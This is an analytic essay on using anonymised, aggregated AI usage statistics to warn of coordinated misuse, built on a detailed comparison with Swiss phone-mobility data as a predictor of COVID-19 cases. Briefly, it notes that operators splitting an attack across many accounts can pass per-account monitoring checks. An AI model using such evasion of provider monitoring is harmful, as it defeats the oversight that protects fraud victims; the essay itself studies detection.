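# Anonymised AI usage statistics as an early warning of coordinated misuse: what Swiss mobility data in the COVID-19 epidemic suggests, and where the comparison fails

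## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model and serves it to users through a chat application or an API, the interface by which other software sends requests. The provider keeps records of this use and can compute statistics from them, such as how many accounts asked for help with tax forms on Tuesday or what share of conversations took place in Korean. Counts and summaries like these, which describe groups of users rather than individuals, are called aggregated usage telemetry. Providers already use them to study and improve their products. The proposal is to also use them as an early warning of coordinated misuse, which is prohibited use of an AI service by one operator or group acting through several accounts.

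The proposal rests on a comparison with epidemiology. Persson, Parie and Feuerriegel (2021), in *Monitoring the COVID-19 epidemic with nationwide telecommunication data*, found that anonymised counts of trips in Switzerland, derived from mobile-phone signals, predicted reported COVID-19 cases 7 to 13 days ahead. A surge in some kind of AI use might give similar warning of a wave of fraud.

Suppose an AI provider counts the accounts that ask for short messages in Polish about a missed parcel delivery each day. On an ordinary Monday there are about 400, most of them shops and couriers. One Monday there are 1,150. If the extra accounts belong to a fraud ring drafting text messages for the following week, the provider has a sign of the fraud before the first victim calls a bank and before the police or a regulator hear of it. The provider could have its own staff watch the count, or publish it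 so that banks and regulators can watch too. The question is whether anyone could learn enough from such a rise, soon enough, to justify acting on it.

Providers already look for misuse through account-level monitoring, which means examining the conversations or metadata of identifiable accounts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a team that looks for suspicious activity, reviews what the user was doing, identifies who is responsible where the evidence allows, and bans the accounts (*Threat Intelligence*). This works less well when an operator spreads the work across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) starts from the premise that the harm in misuse incidents rarely lies in a single request, so a check on one account at a time can pass every piece of an attack. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which describes a tool for grouping conversations,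 gives a real example in which the company removed a network of spam accounts although no single conversation had broken its rules.

### What a provider can record, and what survives counting

The statistics could draw on detailed records. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists names, payment details and transaction history; prompts and uploaded files; the internet address, date and time of each request; the features people use and the actions they take; and their country, time zone and device identifiers. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 also covers the outside applications users connect to its service, according to a comparison of policy versions by ConductAtlas. OpenAI's policy does not apply to content the company processes for business customers, including API users. Separate agreements govern that content, and an operator who automates requests may well be using the API.

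Much of this can become a group statistic, but each kind of record loses something on the way.

| What the provider records | What can survive as a group statistic | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of requests | Totals and averages per day | Which accounts make up the total |
| Topic | Accounts per topic, once software has sorted the conversations | The wording, and topics too rare to show |
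| Tools called, such as web search or code execution | Share of sessions that call each tool | The order of steps within a session |
| Language and country | Counts for each | Small combinations of the two |
| Timing | Counts by hour or day | The daily rhythm of one account |
| Account details | Number of new accounts | Names, and the link between one day's use and the next |
| Payment and network metadata | Number of cards or internet addresses that serve many accounts | Which accounts share them |

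The last row matters most for coordinated misuse. Coordination is a relation between accounts, which a count of accounts by topic does not record. A provider can keep some of this information by computing it before removing the identifiers, for instance by counting the payment cards that each pay for more than twenty accounts. If the provider does not compute that figure then, no one can recover it from the statistics later.

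Totals can also hide heavy use by a few users. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a company whose monthly bill for AI agents rises from $22,000 to $22,500 to $23,000. Attackers could be sending queries that cost 10 to 100 times the usual amount while the bill appears to grow normally, and the total would not show which users were sending them.

An aggregation threshold is the smallest number of people or accounts a group must contain before the provider shows anything about it. With a threshold of 50, the 400 Polish accounts appear, but three accounts making the same request in Faroese do not. This protects the privacy of those three users, but it also hides a fraud ring that runs thirty accounts in a category where nobody else is active.

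### Anonymous, aggregated and pseudonymous data

Privacy policies tend not to distinguish between these ideas. OpenAI, for example, writes that it will "aggregate or de-identify" personal data so that the data no longer identifies the user. Whether anyone can trace a suspicious statistic back to an account depends on these differences.

Pseudonymous data still has one row per person, with a code in place of the name. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), pseudonymisation means processing data so that no one can attribute it to a person without extra information, which the holder must keep separate and protect (summarised by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 2025). A usage log with "USER12345" in place of an email address is a typical case, and Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), since replaced, gives that code as an example. Under that policy, Anthropic separated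 flagged conversations from user IDs when it trained its safety classifiers, but it could re-identify them to enforce its rules. The possibility of re-identification is what makes pseudonymous data useful for investigating misuse. It is also why the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data protection regulators, treats data as personal if someone could attribute it to a person using such extra information, as its guidelines on pseudonymisation explain (EDPB, 2025).

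The glossary of the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the board opened for consultation in July 2026, defines aggregated data as data about groups of people without individual records. Such data can still reveal information about one person. In one of the board's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report adds that there are six engineers, and that the five in the product team earn €480,000 between them. Anyone with both documents can subtract to learn that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. Usage counts carry the same risk. If 412 accounts fall into a category nationwide and 411 of those are outside one small town, subtraction reveals that exactly one account in the town falls into that category.

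Whether data is anonymous depends on who holds it as well as on its format. The GDPR treats data as anonymous when it concerns no particular person, or when the holder has no realistic way of working out who that person is. The chance of identification need not be zero, but the EDPB requires it to be insignificant. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026). A coded usage log might therefore be anonymous for a university that cannot find out who the users are, but personal data for the provider that keeps the key.

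This gives the two versions of the proposal different requirements. If a provider publishes daily counts, they must be anonymous even to people who can combine them with other data. If the provider only uses the counts internally, it still has the underlying logs and can trace a surge to the accounts that caused it. It is then monitoring individual accounts again, using the statistics to decide where to look.

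### Differential privacy

A threshold does not stop the subtraction trick, because both published totals can be large, but differential privacy limits it. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's data barely changes a published result, and providers usually obtain it by adding random noise. A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets the limit on that change. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) defines the limit as a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.72, in the probability of any output. If a published count has a 10% chance of exceeding 500 without one user's data, including that data can raise the chance to at most about 11% when ε is 0.1, or about 27% when ε is 1. A smaller epsilon means stronger privacy and more noise.

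When each account counts once, a standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the Polish figure would be off by about 10 accounts on average. That error matters little in a count of 400 but makes a count of 12 unreliable. Gary Howarth of the US standards agency NIST said small groups stand out more and may need more noise when the agency issued its guidelines on differential privacy in March 2025. He saw no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness.

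The guarantee covers one account at a time, so 750 accounts acting together still show up clearly through noise of this size, and an early-warning system is meant to detect such groups. The guarantee also weakens with repetition, so a provider that wants to publish every day has to plan for the total ε. If the same user appears in the count every day for a month, thirty releases at ε = 0.1 can add up to a total ε of 3, which allows a factor of about 20.

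### Indicators and alarms

A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the outcome of interest does. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, developed its system of leading indicators in the 1970s to get early signals of turning points in the economy. *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators* (Gyomai and Guidetti, 2012) lists new orders and construction approvals among its examples, both of which come before the production they lead to. The lead time is the time between a change in the indicator and the matching change in the outcome. If the Polish count jumps on 1 March and reports of parcel fraud jump on 10 March, the lead time is nine days. The daily count of those reports is the outcome series, the record over time of the outcome to be predicted.

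To detect a jump, an analyst needs a baseline, the level of use expected on a given day if nothing unusual is happening. For the Polish count, it might be 400 on a Monday in March and 900 a day in the week before Christmas. Persson and colleagues compared trips with those in the same period of 2019. A service whose user base grows or changes quickly has no such obvious reference year. The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* page also lists as a limit of the method that a baseline may fail to capture the diversity of legitimate use.

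Counts also vary by chance. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, correct for this in a test on Amazon product reviews, into which they inserted artificial manipulation. They measure how far the spread of a product's ratings lies from its normal shape, then subtract the distance that chance alone would produce in a sample of that size. Without the subtraction, every product would look slightly suspicious, and the suspicion would accumulate over time. They caution that a positive result shows the ratings fit the normal shape worse than expected by chance, but does not by itself establish coordination, intent or responsibility. In the Polish example, a courier company's new customer-service software could produce the same jump as a fraud ring.

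An alarm that turns such jumps into warnings will miss some real campaigns and sometimes go off when there is none. If a provider watches 100 categories of use for 100 days, it has 10,000 daily counts. In this example, real campaigns cause a surge in 20 of them. The alarm goes off for 15 of the 20, so its recall, the share of real cases it catches, is 75%. It also goes off for 100 of the 9,980 harmless counts, a false positive rate of about 1%. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 15 out of 115, or 13%. Most alarms are false despite the low false positive rate because harmless counts are so much more common than real cases.

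### Four conditions for a leading indicator

A count of AI use has to meet four conditions before it can serve as a leading indicator of misuse. These are adapted from the tests that economists apply to economic time series.

A mechanism must link the indicator to the outcome. To accept a series into the OECD system, Gyomai and Guidetti require an economic reason for it to move ahead of the economy, as well as a record of it doing so. Parcel fraud has a plausible mechanism, since someone has to write the messages before sending them. Other misuse may leave no gap between the AI use and the harm. When AI agents carry out a hacking attack themselves, the two happen together, so *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* calls for real-time detection.

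The outcome series must be trustworthy, because nobody can check a prediction against a record that is late, patchy or biased. The OECD wanted to predict gross domestic product, but official figures came out only every quarter, so until March 2012 it used monthly industrial production instead. For coordinated misuse, the closest equivalent to an official record is often a provider's own list of confirmed cases. OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since it began its public threat reports in February 2024, according to Gizmodo. That is a small number of cases for estimating a statistical relationship, and it can include only the networks that the company found.

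The relationship between the two series must also be stable. The OECD aims for average lead times of six to nine months with little variation, and it reviews its component series periodically because they can lose their relevance. If a fraud ring sends its messages three days after one surge in usage and three months after the next, the surges give no usable lead time, however large they are. A new model or a price cut can also disrupt the relationship, because either can change within a week what millions of people do with the service.

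Finally, the alarm must come early enough, and be right often enough, for someone to act on it. Producing and checking the counts uses up some of the lead time. If the Polish surge comes nine days before the fraud reports, but the provider needs two days to produce its counts and its analysts wait three more to see whether the rise lasts, four days remain to warn the banks. The precision needed depends on the response to the alarm. With 13% precision, a provider might reasonably ask an analyst to spend an hour on each alarm, but it could not reasonably ban every account in the category, because most of them would belong to shops and couriers.

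## How Swiss phone signals became a predictor of COVID-19 cases

According to *Understanding the Dynamics of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Switzerland confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 25 February 2020 and had counted 29,905 by 3 May. Case counts lagged behind the epidemic because infected people were usually counted only after they fell ill, got tested and received the result. Persson and colleagues wanted an earlier measure, so they used the number of trips, because people who travel less tend to meet fewer others.

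### From phone signals to trip counts

The data came from Swisscom, a large Swiss telecommunications company that sells statistics about people's movements through a platform called Mobility Insights. A mobile network is divided into cells, and the operator must keep track of which cell each active phone is in. Swisscom's *Analyses Coronavirus* (2020) explains that the platform uses these records, without GPS positions or data from apps. Customers did not have to install anything to be included, but they could opt out.

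Each contact between a phone and an antenna, called a ping, leaves a record of the SIM card's number, the date and time, and the antenna. A phone pings whenever it connects to a new antenna, and otherwise every five minutes. Swisscom had almost 30,000 antennas, or about nine per postcode area. Persson and colleagues describe the pings as coming from every SIM card in the country, including those of foreign visitors and other companies' customers.

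Swisscom then estimated where each SIM card was, a step the researchers call triangulation. For each ping, an algorithm assigned probabilities to the possible positions, based on the likely distance from the antenna and the direction the antenna pointed. When the estimates were compared with more than 6,000 self-reported trips, the median error was 132 metres.

Swisscom counted trips from these positions. A trip is a move from one postcode area to another after the card has stayed in one place for 20 minutes. Swiss postcode areas average 12.9 square kilometres, so a commute to the next town counts as a trip, but a walk to a nearby shop usually doesn't. Each trip is counted in both the postcode where it starts and the one where it ends, and a trip across midnight is counted on both days. The totals therefore overstate the number of journeys, but this has little effect on comparisons over time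 because the same rules apply every day.

Swisscom also labelled each trip by means of transport (train, highway or other road) and purpose. To identify commuting, it treated the postcode where a SIM card spent most time between 8 pm and 8 am as the owner's home, and the one where it spent most time between 8 am and 5 pm as the workplace. The researchers describe the SIM numbers as anonymised, but Swisscom still had to follow the same card from one day to the next. An AI provider likewise needs individual records before it can count shared payment cards.

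Finally, the researchers added up the trips for each day and each of the 26 cantons, Switzerland's states. They chose cantons over smaller areas because the government published daily case counts only by canton, and restrictions also applied to whole cantons. This step reduced about 1.5 billion trips, made between 10 February and 26 April 2020, to 26 totals a day for 77 days, or about 2,000 numbers. Even the smallest canton, Appenzell Innerrhoden, had about 16,000 inhabitants. Swisscom extracted the network records every night, so the data were available the following day.

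These totals missed some people and counted others twice. Children and older people may use phones less, and someone with a phone and a tablet could count as two travellers. To see how much this mattered, Persson and colleagues compared the phone data with a survey of 2,561 people chosen to represent the population. Average daily distance in the phone data accounted for 97% of the variation in average daily distance in the survey. For individual trip categories, the figure ranged from 65% to 97%.

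The counts fell steeply in March. From 25 March to 1 April, the first week with all restrictions in force everywhere, there were about 95 million trips, down 49.1% from about 186 million in the same week of 2019. (The article's main text dates this week to 24 February, before any restrictions began, but a figure caption has the right dates.) The lowest point came on Sunday 22 March, when trips in the average canton were 61.6% below the matching Sunday a year earlier.

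### How much the restrictions reduced travel

Between 10 and 25 March, Switzerland and its neighbours introduced five kinds of restriction: bans on gatherings of more than 100 and more than five people, and closures of schools, venues and borders. Persson and colleagues estimated the effect of each on travel with a regression, a formula whose constants they fitted to the data. In slightly simplified form, it is:

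log M = log P + α + δ + γ log z + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄ + β₅d₅

M is the expected number of trips in a canton on a given day, and P is the canton's population. The constant α differs by canton to account for lasting differences such as population density, and δ differs by day of the week. The number z is the days since the canton's first reported case, plus one, and its term accounts for voluntary changes in travel as people react to the epidemic. Each d represents one restriction and equals 1 when it is in force and 0 otherwise. Each β measures the effect of a restriction on trips. A β of −0.286, for example, multiplies expected trips by e^−0.286, or 0.751, a fall of 24.9%.

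The researchers described how the actual counts scatter around M with a negative binomial distribution, which suits counts that vary more than they would by chance alone.

The researchers call their approach a difference-in-difference analysis. If trips in a canton fall after a border closes, something else that happened that week may be the cause. The researchers therefore compare the fall with the change over the same days in cantons where the restriction was not yet in force. For instance, St. Gallen's border with Austria closed on 14 March, while Lucerne, a similar canton, had no border restriction until 25 March. Suppose trips dropped to 70% of their earlier level in St. Gallen and to 75% in Lucerne. The researchers would then attribute only the difference, a fall of about 7% (from 75 to 70), to the border closure.

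This gives a causal effect only if travel would have changed in parallel across cantons without the restrictions, and if a restriction in one canton did not change travel in another. Persson and colleagues found no marked shift in trips before the restrictions began, which supports the first assumption. They call the second debatable, since people may stay at home when a neighbouring canton imposes restrictions.

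The table gives their estimates. A 95% credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right.

| Restriction | Start | Estimated change in trips | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on gatherings of more than 100 | 13 March in all cantons | A smaller fall than for the ban on more than five | Entirely separate from that of the ban on more than five |
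| School closures | 16 March in all cantons | −21.6% | −25.0% to −17.9% |
| Venue closures | 17 March (Ticino 14 March) | −22.3% | −29.0% to −15.6% |
| Ban on gatherings of more than five | 20 March (Jura and Vaud 18 March) | −24.9% | −27.6% to −22.1% |
| Border closures | 10 to 25 March, depending on the canton | No clear effect | Includes zero |

The researchers write that the starting dates varied greatly between cantons, but in their own timetable this is true only of border closures. Schools closed on the same day in every canton, and the ban on gatherings of more than 100 also had a single starting date, so neither restriction could be studied by comparing cantons with and without it. The estimates for these two restrictions instead depend on comparing travel before and after, with a time trend used in place of a comparison between cantons. When the researchers added a separate constant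 for each week, some of the effects shrank and the interval for school closures widened. Travel clearly fell overall, but it is much less certain how much of the fall was due to each of the five restrictions, which all began within about two weeks.

### Linking trips to later cases

The second regression uses trips to predict cases. Persson and colleagues kept most of the formula but replaced the five restrictions with a single term for earlier travel:

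log Y(t) = log P + α + δ + γ log z + ξ log m(t − s)

Y(t) is the expected number of new cases that a canton reports on day t, and m(t − s) is the number of trips there s days earlier. The other terms have the same roles as before, with newly fitted values. The weekday constant, for example, now accounts for fewer tests at weekends. The canton constant also accounts for each canton's average level of travel, so ξ reflects changes within cantons and not lasting differences between them. ξ is roughly the percentage by which cases change when earlier trips change by 1%.

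The researchers fitted this formula separately for each delay s from 7 to 13 days, partly because travel on neighbouring days is too similar for a single regression to separate the contributions of the seven delays. Each canton's data run from its first reported case to 5 April, just before the Easter holidays, a span of three to six weeks.

A 1% fall in trips predicted 0.88% fewer reported cases 7 days later (95% credible interval 0.7% to 1.1%) and 1.11% fewer 13 days later (0.9% to 1.6%). The researchers had expected a value around 1% but treated anything from 0 to 2% as quite possible, so the narrower intervals come mostly from the data. All kinds of trips predicted cases, though commuting trips did so less strongly than others.

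Suppose a canton would report 100 new cases on a certain day if travel stayed normal, but trips fell by 49.1%, as they did nationally, to 0.509 of their usual level. If the fall happened 7 days before that day, the formula predicts 100 × 0.509^0.88, or about 55 cases. If it happened 13 days before, the formula predicts 100 × 0.509^1.11, or about 47. The credible intervals for ξ give ranges of 48 to 62 cases for the 7-day prediction and 34 to 54 for the 13-day one.

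Those ranges describe the uncertainty about the average, and a single day's count can be much further from it. In the 7-day regression, the fitted scatter implies a standard deviation of about 31 cases around an expected 55, compared with about 7 from pure chance. A count of 80 on such a day would be unremarkable and no evidence to an official that the relationship had broken down. The estimates of ξ are as precise as they are because they pool hundreds of these noisy days across 26 cantons.

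The formula also leaves out recent case counts, so ξ does not measure how much trips add to a forecast based on those counts alone. Someone who knew only that cases had been falling for a week could predict, without phone data, that they would keep falling. The researchers fitted the formula to the same days it describes, so "predicts" means that earlier trips and later cases moved together in the data. It would take a separate test to show whether trips can forecast future cases.

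### Where the lead time comes from

Trip counts can change before case counts do because phone data reflect trips on the day they happen, while infections are reported later. If a traveller catches the virus on a trip, several days pass before symptoms appear. The traveller then has to decide to get tested, a laboratory has to produce a result, and the canton has to report it.

The incubation period, the time from infection to symptoms, varies from person to person. Linton, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Incubation Period and Other Epidemiological Characteristics of 2019 Novel Coronavirus Infections* that it lasts 2 to 14 days, with an average of about 5. A sudden drop in contact therefore shows up in case counts gradually, over a week or more.

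Persson and colleagues chose the range of 7 to 13 days before fitting anything. They took from earlier research an average incubation period of 5.1 days and an estimate that 97.5% of people who develop symptoms do so within 11.5 days. Adding two days for reporting gave them approximately 7 and 13. (The 5.1 days is the median in the study they cite. The mean was 5.5, according to the review *The incubation period during the pandemic of COVID-19*.) The regressions then showed that trips were related to cases at every delay in this range. The researchers did not test delays of 5 or 16 days for reported cases, so the relationship may hold there too. The lead time comes from medical knowledge about the disease, and the phone data are consistent with it.

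Two days is a short time to allow for everything that happens after the first symptoms. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* (Huisman, Scire et al., 2022) uses averages of 5.3 days from infection to symptoms and 5.5 days from symptoms to a confirmed case for countries without detailed records of their own. These total about 11 days, which is within the Swiss range. But both delays vary a lot. If they vary independently, roughly half of all infections would enter the case counts before day 7 or after day 13.

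The delay can also change during an epidemic. For Switzerland, Huisman and colleagues had individual case records from the health authorities, and they let the delays in their model vary over time to reflect changes such as better contact tracing or overburdened health offices. If laboratories fall behind, the lead time grows even though the virus and people's travel haven't changed. The lead time from a count of parcel-fraud messages would also grow if banks took longer to log customers' complaints.

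Results for hospital admissions and deaths partly support the proposed chain. Persson and colleagues tested both in place of cases, with delays of 10 to 20 days, and fewer trips again predicted lower numbers. For deaths, the relationship was unclear at 10 and 11 days and appeared only at longer delays, as one would expect. But it was already there at 12 days, whereas the averages that Huisman and colleagues use imply about 20 days between infection and death. Travel dropped in March and stayed low, so the number of trips 12 days before a given date was often similar to the number 20 days before it. A regression on such data can find a relationship at a delay shorter or longer than the typical one.

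The effects of less contact also build up, because each infection avoided prevents others later. A lasting fall in travel can therefore turn growth into decline. Epidemiologists describe this with the effective reproductive number, the average number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect. The epidemic shrinks while this number is below 1. The Swiss formula leaves out this build-up, so permanently halving travel lowers expected cases by a proportion that stays fixed over time. That may be adequate over a few weeks, but epidemics do not behave this way over months. The build-up might also help explain why the predicted fall was larger at 13 days than at 7. The researchers attribute that difference to the longer window covering more of the incubation periods.

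### Association, cause and the case for caution

The restrictions reduced travel, but they also reduced infections in ways unrelated to travel. A ban on gatherings, for example, can stop a dinner between neighbours who would never have left their postcode area. Persson and colleagues deliberately left the restrictions out of the case regression, and they say its results are therefore associations. The formula predicts what happens to cases when restrictions lower both travel and infections, but not what would happen if a snowstorm kept people at home for a week.

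A warning system may not need a signal that causes the outcome it predicts, just as a smoke detector is useful although smoke does not cause fire. But the relationship between signal and outcome has to persist, and one that depends on a shared cause can disappear when that cause changes. If people had begun to travel again while still avoiding large gatherings, the extra trips would have added fewer cases than the spring data suggested.

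Persson and colleagues tried to separate the two routes with a mediation analysis, which divides each restriction's effect on cases into a part that runs through travel and a part that does not. They conclude that the restrictions worked to a large degree through mobility. Their estimates support this for border closures, which seem to have reduced cases only by reducing travel, and to some extent for venue closures, where travel accounted for about a third of the effect at several delays, but not for the ban on gatherings of more than five people. In the supplement, they estimate that this ban lowered cases by around 6 to 8% through travel at the longer delays. The part unrelated to travel was several times as large, with credible intervals from 18.8–38.7% at 13 days to 35.9–50.5% at 8 days.

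These figures also give a rough idea of how much of the headline relationship is due to travel itself. If the ban cut trips by about a quarter in this analysis too, a 6 to 8% fall in cases through travel means that each 1% fall in trips accounts for only about 0.2 to 0.3% fewer cases, compared with about 1% in the other regression. Trips would then have predicted cases in spring 2020 mostly because they reflected how strongly people were complying with restrictions in general.

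Testing also complicates the results, because a canton that tests more people finds more cases. Switzerland did not publish daily tests by canton at the time, so the researchers divided the national total among the cantons by population. When they added this estimate to the regression, trips still predicted cases 10 to 13 days later, but the results for 7 to 9 days became inconclusive. The researchers suspect a statistical side effect, since the number of tests can itself depend on earlier travel. When they used the share of positive tests instead, the results were almost the same as without any correction. Adding a separate constant for each week also weakened the relationship, and at some delays it was no longer distinguishable from zero. In this check and the one using estimated test numbers, the relationship held up better at longer delays.

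Each canton reported its own cases, and *Understanding the Dynamics of the COVID-19 Pandemic* notes that the accuracy and rate of reporting differed between cantons. If a canton always found one infection in five, its constant α would absorb the shortfall. But if it started finding one in three, its case count would rise even if infections were steady. The hospital figures are reassuring because admissions depend much less on how many people get tested.

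Persson and colleagues also list among the study's limits that it covers a single wave in one country. The data stop soon after travel reached its low point. With a 13-day delay, cases on 5 April correspond to trips on 23 March, three days after the last nationwide ban on gatherings took effect. Huisman and colleagues estimate that the Swiss reproductive number fell below 1 on 22 March, although their method smooths sudden changes and the true date may be earlier. With an average delay of 11 days, infections from 22 March would appear in the case counts around 2 April. The regression therefore includes only a few days of cases from when the epidemic was shrinking.

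The data also contain no real surge in travel. In the formula, a 1% rise in trips predicts more cases just as a 1% fall predicts fewer, but the data consist mainly of a steep drop that the government had ordered and announced, so officials knew when it would start and why. An AI provider looking for coordinated misuse would have to notice an unannounced rise without knowing its cause. Researchers needed data from the rest of the year to learn whether trips could also give warning when cases were rising. *Estimating the effect of mobility on SARS-CoV-2 transmission* extends the analysis to December 2020.

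## How well mobility held up as a predictor

Trips in Switzerland and later cases moved together in spring 2020. To be usable for forecasting, mobility must also predict cases outside the data used to fit the formula, do so more accurately than recent case counts, and keep working after the first wave.

### Forecasts for cantons the model had not seen

Schwabe, Persson and Feuerriegel (2021), in *Predicting COVID-19 Spread from Large-Scale Mobility Data*, used the Swisscom trips to build a forecasting model. They started from a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Researchers have used such models to forecast earthquakes, which set off aftershocks, and they suit infections for the same reason. In slightly simplified form, the model is:

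λ(t) = Σ [y(u) + α n(u)] × R × φ(t − u), summed over all days u before t

λ(t) is the expected number of new cases in a canton on day t, and y(u) is the number it reported on an earlier day u. R is the reproduction number, or further cases per case. The function φ spreads these further cases over the following days in line with the incubation period, which averages about 5.5 days in the model. Suppose a canton reports 100 cases on 1 April and R stays at 1.5. The model expects those 100 cases to lead to 150 more, about 27 of them on 6 April.

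Mobility enters the model in two places. The first is R, which depends on the number of trips within the canton, split by purpose and means of transport, and on the day's maximum temperature. R falls when people travel less, so the model includes the build-up over time that the regression by Persson and colleagues left out. The second is n(u), the estimated number of infected people arriving from elsewhere. If people make 10,000 trips from a canton where 100 of 500,000 inhabitants are infected, the estimate is two infected arrivals. The constant α weights these arrivals relative to local cases.

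To test the model, the researchers left out one canton at a time, fitted the model to the other 25 and forecast cases in the omitted canton 5 to 21 days ahead. They did the same with six other models. The table gives each model's root mean squared error, which measures the typical forecast error in daily cases and gives extra weight to large errors.

| Model | How it predicts cases | Error |
|---|---|---|
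| Mobility-marked Hawkes model | As described above | 13.3 |
| Neural network | Learns a flexible formula from past cases and other data | 15.4 |
| Negative binomial regression | Uses earlier trips, time trends and a constant for each canton | 19.4 |
| Simpler Hawkes model | Uses population data but ignores trips between cantons | 22.2 |
| ARMAX | Adds up weighted past cases, past errors and other data | 28.8 |
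| Random forest | Combines the predictions of many decision trees | 32.8 |
| SEIR model | Moves people through stages of infection, at a rate that depends on mobility | 36.5 |

Schwabe and colleagues report a 15.52% improvement over the best competing model, the neural network. They divided the difference between the two models' errors by their own model's error, which is the smaller. Measured the usual way, as a reduction from the neural network's error, the improvement is 13.4%. The improvement comes from the model's structure rather than the mobility data, because the competing models had that data too. The researchers did not run their model without the mobility data.

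The closest test to running the model without movement data replaced the Swisscom trips with Google's public statistics on visits to places such as shops and workplaces, which raised the error by 10.6%. But Google's data do not show travel between cantons, so this version also left out infected people arriving from other cantons. Its error was 7.7% higher than that of a Swisscom version that left them out too. Better movement data therefore helped somewhat, but this comparison can't show how well the model would have done with no movement data.

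The test was also easier than real forecasting. The model was fitted without the missing canton, but it used data from the other 25 for the same weeks, under mostly the same restrictions. A forecaster in mid-March would not have had April data from those cantons. The researchers also describe a procedure that updates R for each later day from the trips made up to that day. If they used the actual trips, the forecasts relied on data that nobody would have had in time.

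Even under these conditions, the forecasts for Geneva were too low. Cases there peaked considerably later than in other cantons, and the delay between the drop in travel and the peak was much longer. So the lead time could vary within one small country during a single wave.

### What movement data add to past cases

Ilin, Annan-Phan and colleagues (2020), in *Public Mobility Data Enables COVID-19 Forecasting and Management*, ran the same model with and without movement data from Google, Facebook and other companies. In US counties, the median ten-day forecast was 21% too high with the data and 79% too high without it. In Italian provinces, it was 13% too high with the data and 168% too high without it. In Chinese prefectures, it was about 130% too high either way. For Los Angeles, the model predicted 12,650 cases by 15 April 2020 with the data and 30,716 without it; the actual number was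 10,496.

These gains are so large partly because of how the researchers set up the test. They used the actual movement during the ten days, which a real forecaster would have to guess. The model without movement data also tended to carry the early growth forward as if there had been no lockdown, whereas a forecaster who knew about the lockdown would have expected cases to slow down.

Researchers in Israel found a smaller gain. Their best model for new cases combined the previous week's average with a measure of movement inside each region, and predicted the next seven days with 17.3% less error than models without movement data. For the share of tests that came back positive, error fell by 10.2%. Klein, Zenteno and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting hospital-level COVID-19 admissions using real-time mobility data*, also concluded that movement data could help five Massachusetts hospitals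 forecast admissions accurately further ahead during the first surge.

McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) ran a stricter test in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, although none of their indicators measured mobility. They divided the United States into 306 hospital regions and made forecasts for June to December 2020. Their basic formula predicted cases 7 to 21 days ahead from the current count and the counts one and two weeks earlier. They then added one indicator at a time. Three came from medical insurance claims, one from a survey asking whether people knew someone nearby who was ill, and one from Google searches about loss of smell or taste.

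The indicators generally improved the forecasts, but only modestly. Replacing them with random noise essentially removed the improvement, so the indicators contained real information. They helped most when cases were flat or falling. When cases were rising, which is when an early warning matters, only the Google searches beat the basic formula on average, and two of the insurance indicators sometimes made the forecasts much worse.

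McDonald and colleagues used only the figures available on each forecast date. Health offices and insurers often correct their numbers for weeks afterwards, and tests on the corrected numbers made the forecasts look up to 10% better than they would have been in practice. Google had added noise to the search data for differential privacy, and in most regions the noise was too large compared with the number of searches, so on average only 105 of the 306 regions had a usable value.

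Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin (2023), in *The limits of human mobility traces to predict the spread of COVID-19*, tested movement data without committing to any forecasting formula. They used a quantity called transfer entropy:

transfer entropy = H(cases now, given past cases) − H(cases now, given past cases and past movement)

H measures uncertainty. If past movement adds no information beyond what past cases already provide, the two terms are equal and the result is zero. Short records can produce a positive result by chance, so the researchers subtracted the result they got from shuffled data.

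A study of 233 provinces in Austria, France, Italy and Spain from September 2020 to July 2021 tested whether past data gave significant information about later COVID-19 cases and deaths. As a check, it started with past cases, which should help to predict deaths. They gave significant information about deaths two weeks later in 79% of provinces. Movement between places within a province gave significant information about cases two weeks later, close to the Swiss lead time, in only 19% of provinces, and in at most 27% at any delay from two to eight weeks. A measure of how often Facebook users were in the same place at the same time did better at longer delays, reaching 35% of provinces for cases and 40% for deaths.

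Where movement or contact data helped, they explained another 4 to 6% of the outcome on average. Results were clearer for larger areas. Movement between places was informative about cases in all 12 French regions tested, probably because random variation matters less in larger counts. This is a problem for anyone monitoring many narrow categories of AI use, because the counts in each category would be small and therefore noisier.

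Movement data had been far more informative at the start of the epidemic. *Human mobility and COVID-19 initial dynamics* (Iacus, Santamaria and colleagues, 2020) found that mobility alone could explain up to 92% of the initial phase in France and Italy. That study used a different method and a different outcome, deaths above the normal level, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the contrast raises the question of whether the relationship weakened over time.

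### The second Swiss wave

*Estimating the effect of mobility on SARS-CoV-2 transmission* compares Switzerland's first wave (2 March to 7 April 2020) with its second (1 October to 10 December). It measures mobility as the average distance travelled each day by 2,561 people, based on phone records. Persson and colleagues had used the same people's travel to check their trip counts. The outcome is the effective reproduction number, which a Swiss scientific task force had estimated from hospital admissions and dated back to the time of infection, so the regression compares travel and transmission on the same day. It also includes a term for each main restriction, to separate the effect of travel from the restrictions' other effects.

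| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in daily distance, compared with February 2020 | 73% | 44% |
| Fall in the reproduction number for each 1% less travel (95% credible interval) | 0.73% (0.34–1.03%) | 1.04% (0.66–1.42%) |
| Largest fall in the reproduction number attributed to travel | 52% | 32% |
| Estimated reproduction number at that point | 0.61 | 0.87 |

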